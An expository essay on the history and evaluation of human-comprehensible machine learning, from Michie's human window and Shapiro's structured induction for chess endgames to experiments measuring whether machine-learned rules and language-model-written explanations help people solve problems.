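The people's contribution is less clear. They may have used their knowledge of chemistry to discard conditions that made no sense. But the gain could also be mostly statistical. Some conditions in a set of 59 rules about 55 drugs probably reflect chance features of a few compounds, and keeping only the common features would remove many of them even if the person knew no chemistry. Michie's description of the procedure fits this second explanation quite well, and he expected programmers to consider automating the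 step once people had developed it.

The 85% might also be too high. If the researchers made the consensus rules once, after looking at rules learned from all 55 drugs, the drugs held back for testing had already influenced the rules. Michie does not say how they avoided this. A useful comparison would have been a third set of rules, made by a program that only counted features within each training sample.

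Michie anticipated a different objection, from purists who wanted to study learning algorithms free of human interference. He replied that the field should design algorithms so that "human brains, not Martian, can use the products".

### Who chooses the attributes

AQ could use a robot's smile only because someone had included a column for it. People also chose the attributes in the soybean study, and the system described by Michalski and colleagues favoured those a grower could easily observe in the field. Bloomfield argues in *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction* that the choice of attributes is perhaps the most crucial input to the process, and that the program cannot help with it. His main example was Expert-Ease, a commercial package that learned decision trees.

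In an example Bloomfield borrows from another critic, every patient in a set of records has a different age, so age separates the diagnoses perfectly even if it has nothing to do with the disease. A doctor would spot that, but Bloomfield was more worried about spurious attributes that sound reasonable, because the usual safeguard was to ask an expert whether the learned rule was intelligible and plausible. Experts may not decide by rules, in which case their approval of a rule is weak evidence that it captures their knowledge. They may also adapt to the method, describing cases in the terms the engineer seems to want.

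This is a serious problem for Michalski's postulate, because experts are likely to let through a rule that looks like one they would write. Bloomfield wanted experts involved from the beginning and more substantial arguments behind plausible rules. Clancey had asked for something similar when he tried to supply the reasons behind MYCIN's rules.

Bloomfield also gave Expert-Ease ten points on a graph, each labelled by whether it lay on the line *x* = *y*. The obvious rule is "yes if *x* equals *y*, otherwise no". Expert-Ease could only test one coordinate at a time, so it divided the graph into "yes" and "no" blocks. Its tree classified the ten points correctly, but it would give any new point the answer for the block it fell in.

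In *Some comments on rule induction*, a reply in the same journal issue, Bratko and Michie point out that interviewing experts doesn't guarantee the right attributes either. In their experience, learning programs help experts notice where an attribute is missing. Newer programs could also detect irrelevant attributes, such as age in the medical example, if there were enough cases. Bratko and Michie cite a 1976 soybean experiment, in which hand-written rules were 83% accurate and learned ones over 99%, as evidence that experts can supply good examples even when they can't supply good rules. Michie declared that he was a director of the company that supplied Expert-Ease.

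Their comparison with interviews is fair, and Bloomfield offers no evidence that hand-written rules are more dependable. But their remedy for irrelevant attributes measures how well each attribute separates the cases, so it will not remove an attribute, such as which clinic each patient attended, that separates them well for a reason that holds only in those records.

Bratko and Michie respond to the graph example by saying that no rule can express more than its language allows, whether a person or a program writes it. The simple rule becomes learnable once someone adds an attribute for whether *x* equals *y*. This is true, but a person who thinks of adding that attribute has already found the rule.

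Michie reports a chess experiment that makes the same point less trivially. The task was to learn to tell whether a position with two kings and a rook is legal. A tree-learning program trained on 700 positions, described only by the six coordinates of the pieces, scored no better than the 67% achievable by always answering "legal". Michie and a colleague then added 15 attributes, the differences between each pair of coordinates, and the same program reached about 98%, although its trees were still too bulky to read easily. The decisive idea, subtracting coordinates, came from the people who prepared the data. A reader can see which attributes the finished tree uses, but not which useful ones nobody thought to supply.

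## How much a person can hold and work out: the human window

A learned rule can be too much for a person even when all its attributes are familiar. Michie's chess trees contained nothing harder than subtraction, but they were still too bulky. He described these limits as a human window. A program lies inside the window if a person could manage both the memory and the calculation it needs, regardless of its notation.

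Chess endgames have programs at both extremes. Suppose White has a king and a pawn, Black has only a king, and we want to know whether White can force a win. One program could work this out from the rules of chess alone by trying every sequence of moves. It would need very little memory but a huge amount of calculation. Shapiro points out that each position offers about seven moves and that the longest wins take 38 moves, counting both sides, so the search could run to 7^38 positions, or about 10^32. Another program could store the answers for all 83,622 legal positions with Black to move and look them up. That takes almost no calculation, but nobody could memorise the list.

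Human players manage with a few ideas. One is to imagine a square on the board with the pawn's path to the last row as one side. If Black's king can step into the square, it can catch the pawn, unless White's king gets in the way. This rule takes a little memory and calculation, and it replaces a great many entries in the table.

The memory limit depends on the reader. Michie estimates that a chess master stores more than 50,000 patterns, most of them unconsciously. A master can therefore use a rule that mentions a familiar pattern, while a beginner would have to work out the pattern first.

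Van Emden and Vellino consider the same trade-off between memory and time in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. The Chinese room is John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, without understanding a word. Van Emden and Vellino argue that it does not apply to Turing's full test of machine intelligence, but that an equivalent argument applies to a test confined to a chess endgame. They think the human window hints at what a machine's representations would have to be like to count as equivalent to human thought. Later researchers turned Michie's idea into a measurable "cognitive window" and tested it on people.

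### Thompson's table

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, built a table of about four million positions for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can nearly always win, and chess books treated the win as routine. In the late 1970s Thompson invited chess masters to play the queen's side against a program that looked up its moves in the table, and they could not win. The books advised the defender to keep the rook close to the king, but the program often moved it far away, which bewildered the masters.

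Walter Browne, a US champion, bet that he could do it. He started from a position that the table listed as a win in 31 moves, but failed to win within the 50 moves the rules of chess allow. After some weeks of study he tried again from another position and captured the rook on the 50th move.

How such tables are made helps explain why they are so hard to learn from. Shapiro describes the usual method, which works backwards. The program first marks every position in which Black has already lost, then every position from which White can reach one of these in one move. A position with Black to move counts as lost only if all of Black's legal moves lead to White wins, so the program keeps a count of the untested moves for each position and marks the position when none are left. It repeats these steps until it finds nothing new to mark. For an ending with about 200,000 positions and wins of up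 to 38 moves, this takes about 7.6 million steps, which is tiny compared with 10^32.

The result is a list of outcomes, sometimes with the number of moves to the win. The program never produces a general idea such as "keep the rook away from the king." A player who wants to know why the rook moved so far away can only look up more positions.

### Short rules and bulky trees

Replacing a table with rules doesn't guarantee that people can understand the result. In 1977 Don Beal wrote a program of only 48 rules that correctly decides whether king and pawn beat king. Shapiro calls these rules "completely opaque to human inspection". Someone with a good memory could probably learn 48 rules by heart, so the two limits of the human window don't fully explain why the rules are opaque. A reader also has to recognise what the conditions mean in chess.

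The bulky trees had to classify positions with two kings and a white rook as legal or illegal, and the full rule is short. With White to move, a position is illegal if two pieces share a square or if the kings stand next to each other. It is also illegal if the rook is attacking Black's king, because Black would have had to get out of check on the previous move. The rook attacks the king when they share a row or column and the white king isn't between them.

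People who saw only the coordinates of example positions, labelled legal or illegal, found no pattern after several hours. Michie reports that Jane Mitchell, a professional data analyst, found the complete rule after two days using whatever statistical tools she wanted. The decision trees were about 98% accurate and had 40 to 50 nodes each. CIGOL, an inductive logic programming system, learned five theories that were short, clear and explicit but incomplete, the best of which was 91% accurate.

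This is not a clean comparison of trees with logical rules, because CIGOL learned from 100 positions at a time and the trees from 700, and the trees had the subtracted coordinates. But the difference in length makes sense, because a logical theory can list each reason for illegality once, while a tree needs a separate copy of a test on every branch where the question is still open. For example, branches that rule out check from the rook must still test whether the kings are adjacent, and with coordinates each copy of that test takes several comparisons.

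Counting nodes or symbols is only a rough guide to how hard a rule is for people. In 1994, Michie and colleagues set a public challenge to find rules that separate eastbound from westbound toy trains, and scored each rule by its number of distinct symbols. The winning program found a rule of size 16, smaller than the size-19 rule the organisers had used to label the trains. In experiments still in progress in 1995, Jean Hayes Michie found that the symbol count broadly agreed with how complex people judged the rules to be and how long they took to apply them.

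One of the other entries could choose from 1,199 ready-made attributes, such as whether a train has a U-shaped car in front of one with a peaked roof. In measuring a rule's complexity, it counted each attribute according to the length of its definition. If definitions aren't counted, a program can make any rule look short by moving the difficult part into an attribute.

### A theory for Martians

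Shapiro's main experiment used a harder ending. White has a king and a pawn, Black has a king and a rook, and it is White's turn. The pawn stands on a7, one step from becoming a queen. White can win 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions. The program had to sort the positions into "won" and "not won", with draws and losses both counted as "not won". Shapiro found nothing about this ending in the chess books he consulted, and the masters he asked thought nobody could write a complete set of rules for it.

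He first solved the problem with a hierarchy of concepts. He then removed the hierarchy and gave the same 36 basic attributes to Quinlan's ID3 to see what it would produce unaided. ID3 starts with a sample of the cases and builds a tree by choosing, at each point, the attribute that best separates the classes. It tests the tree on the remaining cases, adds some of the cases the tree got wrong to the sample, and builds a new tree. It repeats this until the tree makes no mistakes.

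ID3 could test its trees against every possible case, so they were perfectly accurate. Shapiro generated 50 of them, averaging 96 nodes. Michie calls the smallest "an end-game theory for Martians" and gives its size as 83 nodes, though Shapiro's printout shows 82.

The smallest tree is hard to understand because of the order of its tests as well as its size. One path through it has 14 tests. It begins sensibly, with whether White can capture the rook and whether Black controls the promotion square, but then moves between checks, the position of Black's king, threats from the newly promoted queen and several kinds of double attack. ID3 chose each test because it separated the remaining examples well, so a reader has no reason to expect one test to follow from the last. By the tenth test, a person would have to remember the previous nine answers without any idea that connects them.

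### Naming the concepts

The hierarchy came from structured induction, a method Shapiro developed with Tim Niblett. People divide the problem into subproblems from the top down, and the program learns to solve them from the bottom up.

An expert looks at example positions and says which properties matter for judging them. If a programmer can write a direct test for a property, it becomes a basic attribute. If not, it becomes a concept with its own list of properties, and the process repeats. According to Michie, the expert usually gets stuck after naming about half a dozen tests for a concept and cannot say how to combine them. The learning program takes over at that point.

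The expert enters positions on the keyboard and labels each one. The program calculates the attributes and builds a small tree, and the expert looks for positions that the tree gets wrong. Each one goes into the training examples, and the program builds a new tree. If two positions have identical attributes but different labels, either the expert has made a mistake or the list of attributes is inadequate, and more examples won't help. When the expert is satisfied, the concept gets a name, and the next level up can use it as if it were a basic attribute.

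For the rook ending this produced eight concepts below the top question, on four levels:

```
Is the position won for White?
    Can Black usefully delay the promotion?
        by threatening checkmate
        because White's king is on a8
        because White's king is in check
            Can Black soon attack the promotion square?
        by a double attack
            Does the double attack work?
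    Does Black have a delayed skewer?
```

A skewer is an attack on a piece that must move, exposing another piece behind it. In a delayed skewer, Black first gives a check that forces White's king into line for the skewer.

The top rule is that White wins if White can safely capture the rook, or if none of four other conditions holds. Shapiro counted how many positions each test settles:

| Test, in order | If yes | Positions settled |
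|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | won | 21,391 |
| Can Black usefully delay the promotion? | not won | 43,663 |
| Does a black piece control the promotion square? | not won | 36,081 |
| Is White in stalemate? | not won | 48 |
| Does Black have a delayed skewer? | not won | 101 |
| None of these | won | 108,434 |

A chess player can remember this rule after reading it once or twice, but applying it can still take some work. In just over half the positions, all five answers are "no", and two of the five questions lead to further trees.

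Michie later wrote that the chess master named the concepts, but Shapiro's thesis gives more of the credit to amateurs. Shapiro made the first version in Illinois with two students, Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers, and describes all three as probably "B" players, of ordinary club strength. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, then tried to break it and exposed 23 bugs. Shapiro also split off two of the concepts because an existing piece had grown too long.

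### One position, step by step

In one of Shapiro's examples, White's king is on g8 and the pawn on a7, while Black's king is on c7 and the rook on d4. Capital letters are White's pieces:

```
8   .  .  .  .  .  .  K  .
7   P  .  k  .  .  .  .  .
6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4   .  .  .  r  .  .  .  .
    a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

White can't win by moving the pawn to a8 and making a queen, because Black's rook then goes to d8, where it attacks both the king and the queen. If the king moves away, the rook takes the queen. If the queen takes the rook, Black's king recaptures and only the kings are left.

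The program printed a commentary as it worked, which was Michie's idea. For this position it listed 12 basic tests, nested inside the concepts they belonged to. A shorter version kept only the four that decided the result: White's king is on an edge of the board but not on a8, Black's king isn't in the rook's way, the new queen wouldn't attack Black's king, and Black's king guards the square where the rook will land. Black therefore has a good double attack, which means there is a useful delay, so the position is not won. Shapiro showed Kopec three versions of the commentary, and Kopec clearly preferred the short one.

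The explanation is easy to follow because the attributes do much of the calculation. Programmers wrote the attributes, which average about 15 statements of code. The longest has 41 and checks whether the rook can safely reach a square from which it would give checkmate. A good player can often see that at a glance, but a beginner would have to calculate it and might not find the four-line explanation much help.

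### How well it met the test

Shapiro judged rules by whether they were "brain-compatible", meaning simple enough to understand and apply mentally. The structured solution is larger than the Martian tree, with 108 nodes in nine trees against 82 in one. But none of the nine uses more than seven attributes, and each is used to answer a question that makes sense to a chess player. A reader can check one tree, then forget its details and remember only its name.

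The evidence that people could use the trees is much weaker than the evidence that the trees were correct. Shapiro adopted the limit of seven attributes as a rule of thumb while building the system, so the experiment could not show what happens at eight or twelve. Gordon and Schoppers wrote in their project report that they knew of no evidence that people cannot understand trees of a more general shape. The results chapter grades the trees for brain-compatibility as "poor", "good" or "excellent", but these grades are the author's judgments. Nobody gave the trees to a group of players and measured how many positions they classified correctly. Michie reports that endgame specialists who questioned the system felt that it understood this small subject better than they did at every level, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

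One comparison in the thesis suggests that the expert's involvement mattered. In an earlier experiment on king and pawn against king, a complete table supplied the correct answers. The programmers often changed an attribute to fix a single wrong answer, and the attributes ended up "cumbersome and internally opaque", even though the trees had a simple shape. The rook ending had no table at first, so the expert would have to find the faults, and each attribute had to match what the expert meant by it.

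Requiring perfect accuracy can also make a rule too complex for the human window. One tree in the earlier experiment classified positions by whether the pawn can reach the last row without help from its king. Removing two attributes for rare special cases shrank the tree from 17 nodes to 13, and it still classified 99.998% of the relevant positions correctly. Shapiro suggested that for harder problems it may be better to leave a few exceptions out of the rule and handle them another way.

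A rule can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. The experts had supplied an attribute for whether White is in checkmate, but ID3 left it out because other tests already gave the right answer. In one position, White's king is checkmated on a8, and the program's explanation is that Black has a useful delay because the king is on a8. The verdict is correct, but a chess player would find the explanation absurd. Shapiro proposed letting experts require that certain tests appear, or that they appear in a certain order.

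The thesis ends with the rules in English, as a possible training manual. Michie says the machine produced the English, but Shapiro describes it as a free-hand translation, and it contains a serious mistake. In the tree, Black can soon attack the promotion square if Black's king isn't in the way and any one of four other conditions holds. The manual joins all four with "and". One of them puts Black's king on the a-file and another puts it on the eighth row, so only a king in the corner could satisfy both. The tree answers "yes" in 27,677 of the 30,714 positions that reach it, but someone following the manual would almost always answer "no". MYCIN's builders had generated their English from the rules partly to avoid errors like this.

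Readable rules helped people find errors. After ten weeks of work and 364 examples, the trees still misclassified 15 positions. Shapiro learned this only when a complete table became available, then corrected all 15 in under two hours by reading the commentaries. Earlier errors of similar subtlety had taken about twenty times as long.

The comparison also exposed a mistake in the table. Its builders had assumed that White could always avoid stalemate by promoting the pawn to a rook instead of a queen. But in one position, White captures the black rook while promoting, and either choice stalemates Black.

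### What the structure cost

The method depends heavily on the people who draw up the hierarchy. Shapiro tried to measure their contribution using entropy, the average uncertainty about an answer. If p is the share of positions that White wins, the uncertainty before applying any rule is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) = 0.959 bits per position.

A perfect rule removes all 0.959 bits of uncertainty about whether a position is won. The final hierarchy needed only 61 training examples. Given the same examples and all the basic attributes but no hierarchy, ID3 produced trees that were right on 72% of positions on average, compared with 62% for always answering "won". These trees removed only 0.151 bits. Shapiro credited the remaining 0.808 bits, or 84% of the total, to the hierarchy.

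That figure is rough because, as Shapiro acknowledged, ID3 may simply cope badly with 36 attributes at once. ID3 could also make up for the missing hierarchy with more examples, and needed 175 to build a perfect tree. But the people who used the method had a similar impression. Robert Reinke, a student who helped extend it to a pawn on b7, wrote that he and his partner could often tell what a tree should look like before running ID3. In those cases they used the program mainly to find faults in their attributes. Their solution for that position was 94.8% accurate. Reinke warned that on larger problems, working out a good hierarchy might take unacceptably long.

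The first version of the rook solution took four person-weeks and was 99.1% accurate. Removing nearly all the remaining errors took another six person-weeks. The amount of computing was small compared with this human effort. On average, the unstructured trees took about 15% less computing to run than the structured ones.

Experts were the scarcest resource. When Michie was technical director of a company that sold such systems, its contracts usually specified how many hours a month the client's specialist would provide. Universities had no comparable way to secure an expert's time, and in 1995 Michie thought this was the main reason the method "broadly escaped academic attention" while it spread in industry.

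His evidence from industry is seven case studies from Novacast, a small Swedish company. One system, with more than 150 modules and about 3,000 rules, guided officials through value-added tax. Another used more than 200 linked modules to give advice on preventing rust and painting metal. The company reported that a system that helped foundries control molten iron saved about $50 per ton, and that one that evaluated military units saved about 10 million Swedish crowns a year. These are the vendor's own figures, printed with its director's permission but without details of how they were measured.

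Novacast said that a system for predicting whether breast cancer would return within five years was about 80% accurate, compared with 40% for medical specialists. The 40% figure looks doubtful. It is worse than a coin toss if the specialists had to answer yes or no, and specialists in the AQ15 study averaged 64% on a similar question. Novacast's report is more believable when it says that the specialists liked the rules because they could read and check them.

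The case studies show that companies could build readable systems much larger than Shapiro's, but they don't show that anyone could hold a whole system in mind. Although a tax official can check a single module, keeping each tree small does little to make it easier to see how a change in one of 150 modules affects the rest.

Researchers tried to reduce the human work. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports on a two-year project on automating the development of concepts from examples, and one of its subjects was a chess endgame. One of Shapiro's colleagues was investigating whether a program that groups similar cases could supply the hierarchy. By 1995 Brian Gaines claimed to have a method that learned a transparent solution to the rook ending from the same basic attributes, using general rules with exceptions attached. Michie thought it was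 too early to judge. A program that groups positions still has to find groups that mean something to a chess player, and in Shapiro's experiment people had found those groups.

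## Teaching people as the test of a learned program

To find out whether a program's concepts mean anything to chess players, someone has to teach them to some players and measure whether they improve. Michie's highest grade of machine learning requires such teaching. He set out all three grades in 1988:

- In weak learning, the program's predictions improve as it receives more data.
- In strong learning, the program also states what it has learned in an explicit form, such as rules.
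- In ultra-strong learning, the program also teaches people what it has learned, and they then do better than people who have studied only the data.

Accounts of the middle grade differ. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, take it to require symbols, so Shapiro's 82-node tree would pass, although Michie thought it fit only for Martians. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) takes it to require a form that people can comprehend. On this reading, the program's internal model can take any form as long as what it communicates fits the human window, but someone has to judge what people can comprehend. The top grade replaces that judgment with a count of people's correct answers. In his teaching notes, *Inductive Programming*, Muggleton describes a model that meets this grade as "operationally effective for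 humans".

Michie and Hayes-Michie thought it dangerous to automate jobs such as air-traffic control or nuclear accident warning unless people and computers could both use the same rules. They also wanted programs that could tutor experts in subjects too complex for anyone to master unaided. A pilot study that used learning programs to teach children algebra went well. A. J. Roycroft, a leading scholar of chess endings, studied two bishops against a knight and achieved partial mastery. But he was the only player studied, so the result can't show how much a machine could add to ordinary study.

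Machine learning instead came to focus on accuracy, the only criterion for a learning program in Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition. Muggleton and colleagues think this happened because accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not. They knew of no documented attempt in the thirty years before their own to test a program against Michie's top grade.

### A reading test for programs

Muggleton and colleagues modelled their measure on the reading tests that schoolchildren take. A child reads a short passage and answers questions about it, some of which require inference. In the same way, a person can study a learned program and then apply it to new cases. They define the comprehensibility of a program P for a population S as

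C(S, P) = the mean accuracy with which people from S classify new cases after studying P briefly, without looking at it again.

Like the human window, comprehensibility in this sense depends on the reader.

Michie's top grade needs a second number, the accuracy of people who have studied only the examples from which the program learned. Ai calls the difference between the two the explanatory effect:

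explanatory effect = accuracy with the program's explanation − accuracy after self-teaching.

If it is above zero the explanation is beneficial, and if it is below zero the explanation is harmful.

In the first trial, Muggleton and colleagues gave 43 cognitive science students a made-up chemistry problem. The students saw a list of substances connected by two kinds of relation and had to work out which pairs were "exothermic". The hidden rule was "grandparent" with the names changed. X and Y are exothermic if either relation connects X to some Z, and either relation connects Z to Y. Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, learned this as four rules.

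Of the 22 students who had to find the rule themselves, 13 attempted it and one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new questions, an accuracy of 0.25. A second group of 21 did an unrelated task, received Metagol's rules and averaged 4.33, or 0.62. The explanatory effect is therefore 0.62 − 0.25 = 0.37. When the first group also received the rules, their average rose to 5.24. Using that figure would raise the effect to 0.50, but these students had already worked through the material and taken one test.

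The self-taught score is suspiciously low. Five of the seven items were yes-or-no questions about whether a relation held, so tossing a coin would get 2.5 of them right on average. Many students probably answered "don't know", an option available in the team's other experiment. Measured against coin-tossing, the effect would be about 0.26, which is still substantial.

### Inventing a concept and recognising it

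That other experiment looked at what makes learned rules hard to use. Its 78 students had all taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language, and they answered seven questions on each of four family relations. Some of the rules used predicate invention. A predicate is a named property or relation, and predicate invention means that a learning program defines a new one that was missing from the knowledge it started with. For "grandparent", the two versions were:

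```
Without a new predicate:
    p(X,Y) if father(X,Z) and father(Z,Y)
    p(X,Y) if father(X,Z) and mother(Z,Y)
    p(X,Y) if mother(X,Z) and father(Z,Y)
    p(X,Y) if mother(X,Z) and mother(Z,Y)

With the new predicate p1:
    p(X,Y)  if p1(X,Z) and p1(Z,Y)
    p1(X,Y) if father(X,Y)
    p1(X,Y) if mother(X,Y)
```

The reader has to notice that p1 means "parent". In Shapiro's chess hierarchy, people had named such intermediate concepts.

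Muggleton and colleagues measure a program's length by counting every occurrence of a predicate or variable. The table gives this count for each of the four relations, along with the students' average scores, combined across both versions.

| Relation | Length without p1 | Length with p1 | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.2 |
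| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 4.2 |

The new predicate cuts the rules for great-grandparent to a quarter of their length but lengthens the rules for grandfather, because the definition of p1 takes up more room than it saves. In general, it did not help students answer correctly. The only hint of a benefit was on great-grandparent, among students who saw meaningless names throughout and answered the questions before trying to name the relation. Even there, chance alone would produce such a difference about 9% of the time.

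"Ancestor" has short rules but the lowest scores. Its definition is recursive, meaning that it refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of some Z who is an ancestor of Y. To check whether Jake is an ancestor of Bob, a reader finds that Jake is Alice's father and then has to check whether Alice is an ancestor of Bob. Alice is Ted's mother, so the reader has to check whether Ted is an ancestor of Bob, which he is, because he is Bob's father. The reader has to keep two unfinished questions in mind while answering a third, and the length of the rules doesn't reflect this difficulty. Ancestor always came last in the test order, so tiredness may have contributed to the low scores, although scores had risen over the first three relations.

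Students who could say what a relation meant did much better. For ancestor, those who named it correctly averaged 5.75, and those who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. The successful students may have recognised a familiar idea and answered from what they already knew. Or students who were good at working through the rules may have been more likely to see what the relation meant. Telling students to name the relation before answering did not help, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. The rules reappeared with the questions, so the experiment tested whether students could apply them, not whether they remembered them.

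### Trees, tables and lists

The same knowledge can take the form of a tree, a table or a list of rules. In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues compared these forms in an experiment on judging credit applications. According to Muggleton and colleagues, people were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions next to their results, and clearly preferred them.

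Other experiments favored different formats. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) mentions a 1992 experiment in which people preferred trees to tables for games. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes another in which structured text beat both trees and tables when people had to pick out specific conditions. *RuleMatrix* (2018) finds no consensus that trees are the best way to show rules. The best format probably depends on the task. A table suits someone looking up a complete case but is less useful to someone who wants to know everything that leads to a refusal.

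How the rules depend on each other seems to matter too. In a decision list ("if this, else if that"), the fifth rule applies only when the first four have failed, so nobody can understand it on its own, whereas each rule in a decision set can be read alone. Lakkaraju and colleagues found in 2016 that people answered questions about decision sets faster and more accurately than about decision lists, and were three times as accurate when they described a class in their own words. Layout matters less, since Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) found in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* that some visual design choices strongly affected how efficiently people read rules but had very little effect on accuracy.

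Lage and colleagues tested which kind of complexity hinders readers most. Participants used rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so they couldn't rely on what they knew about food or drugs. They had to predict the system's recommendation, check a recommendation, or say whether changing one fact would change the outcome. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often terms were repeated. New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, for both meals and medicines and in all three tasks.

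This weakens the case for using predicate invention to make programs readable. A new name can shorten the rules, but it gives the reader another idea to learn. The experiment deliberately used unfamiliar concepts, such as the conditions under which an alien wants vegetables, so it doesn't show what happens when an invented concept turns out to be one the reader already knows, such as a skewer for a chess player. The researchers wrote the rules by hand in imitation of learned ones, which let them control each kind of complexity precisely.

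### An explanation that did harm

In Ai's game experiment, people given a learned theory did worse than people who taught themselves, but only in one part of the game. The theory helped in another part.

The game was a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Nine territories lay on three islands, and each held one or more resources. A player won by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource, and these winning sets matched the rows, columns and diagonals of the usual grid. The game was disguised because adults already played the ordinary version well. Three earlier trials with the ordinary version, on university students, German schoolchildren and online workers, had shown no consistent effect.

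A learning program called MIPlain found rules for the first player to win. Besides the basic moves, it had the idea of a pair, which is two marks in a line whose third place is empty. In words, its rules were roughly these:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you exactly two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
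- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair and, once your opponent has blocked it, leaves you able to win in two.

Ai recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose starting scores were close to the average, 29 in each group. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then repeated the original 15, rotated or flipped. During training, both groups learned which of two moves was right. One group also saw text and pictures that explained why, based on MIPlain's rules.

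The explanations helped people find wins in two moves (p = .028, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 3% of the time). They made no difference to wins in one move, and performance on wins in three fell after people saw the explanations (p = .005). A second trial had 13 students. Ai could analyse only nine of them, including just two who were self-taught, so the trial couldn't show much either way.

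Some participants also described their strategies in writing. For wins in two moves, Ai judged only 2 of 37 descriptions high quality in the online group that received explanations, and 1 of 33 in the online group that did not. So the explanations may have improved people's play without enabling them to say what they had learned. For wins in three, nobody wrote a high-quality description.

### The cognitive window

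Ai explains these results with the cognitive window, which turns Michie's human window into two bounds that researchers can calculate, one on the complexity of a theory and the other on the effort of applying it.

The bound on complexity treats a learner as someone searching through possible theories. Suppose that rules come from m templates, each with room for up to j conditions, and that there are p predicates to fill the places. The number of possible theories with n rules is then at most about

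mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n).

In the island game m = 4, j = 2 and p = 2, so each extra rule multiplies the number of possible theories by 4 × 2³ = 32. From the written descriptions, Ai estimated that the online participants could handle two rules, or 1,024 possible theories, and the students four, or about a million. The theory for winning in three moves has seven rules when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion. When a theory exceeds a group's limit, Ai expects explaining it to do harm, because people learn only part of the theory and then make mistakes with it.

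The bound on effort adds up the symbols that someone would have to keep track of while applying the theory. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for each of the nine places and one for the board itself. In one of Ai's examples, working out a single legal move takes 34. If applying the theory takes at least as much effort as solving the problem from the basic rules of the game, Ai expects no benefit. This fits wins in one move, since people already know to complete a line. For wins in two, counting pairs is a shortcut because it saves a player from working through the opponent's replies.

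The window fits the results well, but Ai estimated the limits of two and four rules from the same trial, so the harm from seven rules was not predicted in advance. The trial had only three kinds of position, and the three-move wins differed from the others in difficulty and length of explanation as well as in the number of possible theories. It is also unclear why the number of possible theories should matter to people who have been given the correct one. They have to read and remember it, and the number of rules may be all that affects how hard that is.

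### Merging before sorting

If people can absorb only a few rules at a time, teaching them in stages should help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this with merge sort, a method of putting things in order by repeatedly merging short sequences that are already in order. Starting from 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, it works like this:

```
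4   6   5   2   3   1
4 6     2 5     1 3
2 4 5 6         1 3
1 2 3 4 5 6
```

A version of Metagol needed five rules to learn sorting from scratch but only three if it had learned merging first. A concept learned earlier thus serves the same purpose as an invented predicate.

Participants compared the weights of fruit on a balance, without seeing any numbers, to merge two ordered rows or sort a jumbled one. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 who scored near the average on a reasoning test, in four groups of about 20. Two groups learned merging first, and two learned sorting first. Within each pair, one group received explanations of merging based on Metagol's rules. Each answer's score depended on how closely its order matched the correct one.

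People who learned merging first were clearly better at sorting (p = .001). The explanations had no significant effect on either task. Here Ai and colleagues had used the window to predict in advance that explanations would not help with merging, because the learned rules for merging took no less effort to apply than the basic solution. Finding no effect is weak support, though, when each group has only 20 people.

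Recency could also explain the benefit of learning merging first. Every group took the sorting test at the end, so those who had learned merging first took it right after sorting practice, while the others had worked on merging in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not eliminate such effects.

They also compared the order in which people weighed the fruit with 24 computer sorting methods. In the group that learned merging first without explanations, the number of people who used something like merge sort at least once rose from 2 in training to 9 in the test. In the group that learned merging first with explanations, the number who used something like quicksort rose from 7 to 13. Quicksort divides the items into those lighter and those heavier than a chosen one. It is efficient, and people's answers were better when they used it, so the explanations may have changed how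 people sorted even though average scores stayed much the same. But nobody had taught them quicksort, and it's hard to say why explanations of merging would lead people to it.

### Explanations written by language models

In the game and sorting experiments, researchers turned learned rules into readable explanations with hand-made templates, which someone has to rewrite for every new subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate the writing of explanations. An inductive logic programming system learned a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. Language models trained on computer code described its programs in English, and another condensed the descriptions into an explanation. Three language models then graded the results for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail.

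The strategy is to choose the test that provides the most information. If a fault could be in any of eight places, a test that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, but a one-and-seven split provides only 0.54. After the lessons, participants chose a first test for several circuits. They then faced two problems with the same structure, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. Their score was the information their choice provided, scaled so that the best test earned full marks.

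Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people and analysed data from 144 of them. Of these, 40 taught themselves, 62 received the automated explanations and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Average scores did not differ significantly on circuits (p = .32), pipes (p = .85) or lists (p = .41).

The ratings from the models that served as judges had suggested a better result. These models scored the automated explanations above those that a single language model produced directly, and above the templates from the game and sorting experiments. They also gave high marks to some explanations that made the critical error of ignoring the structure of the circuit. People had to check the best-rated explanations and select correct ones before the trial.

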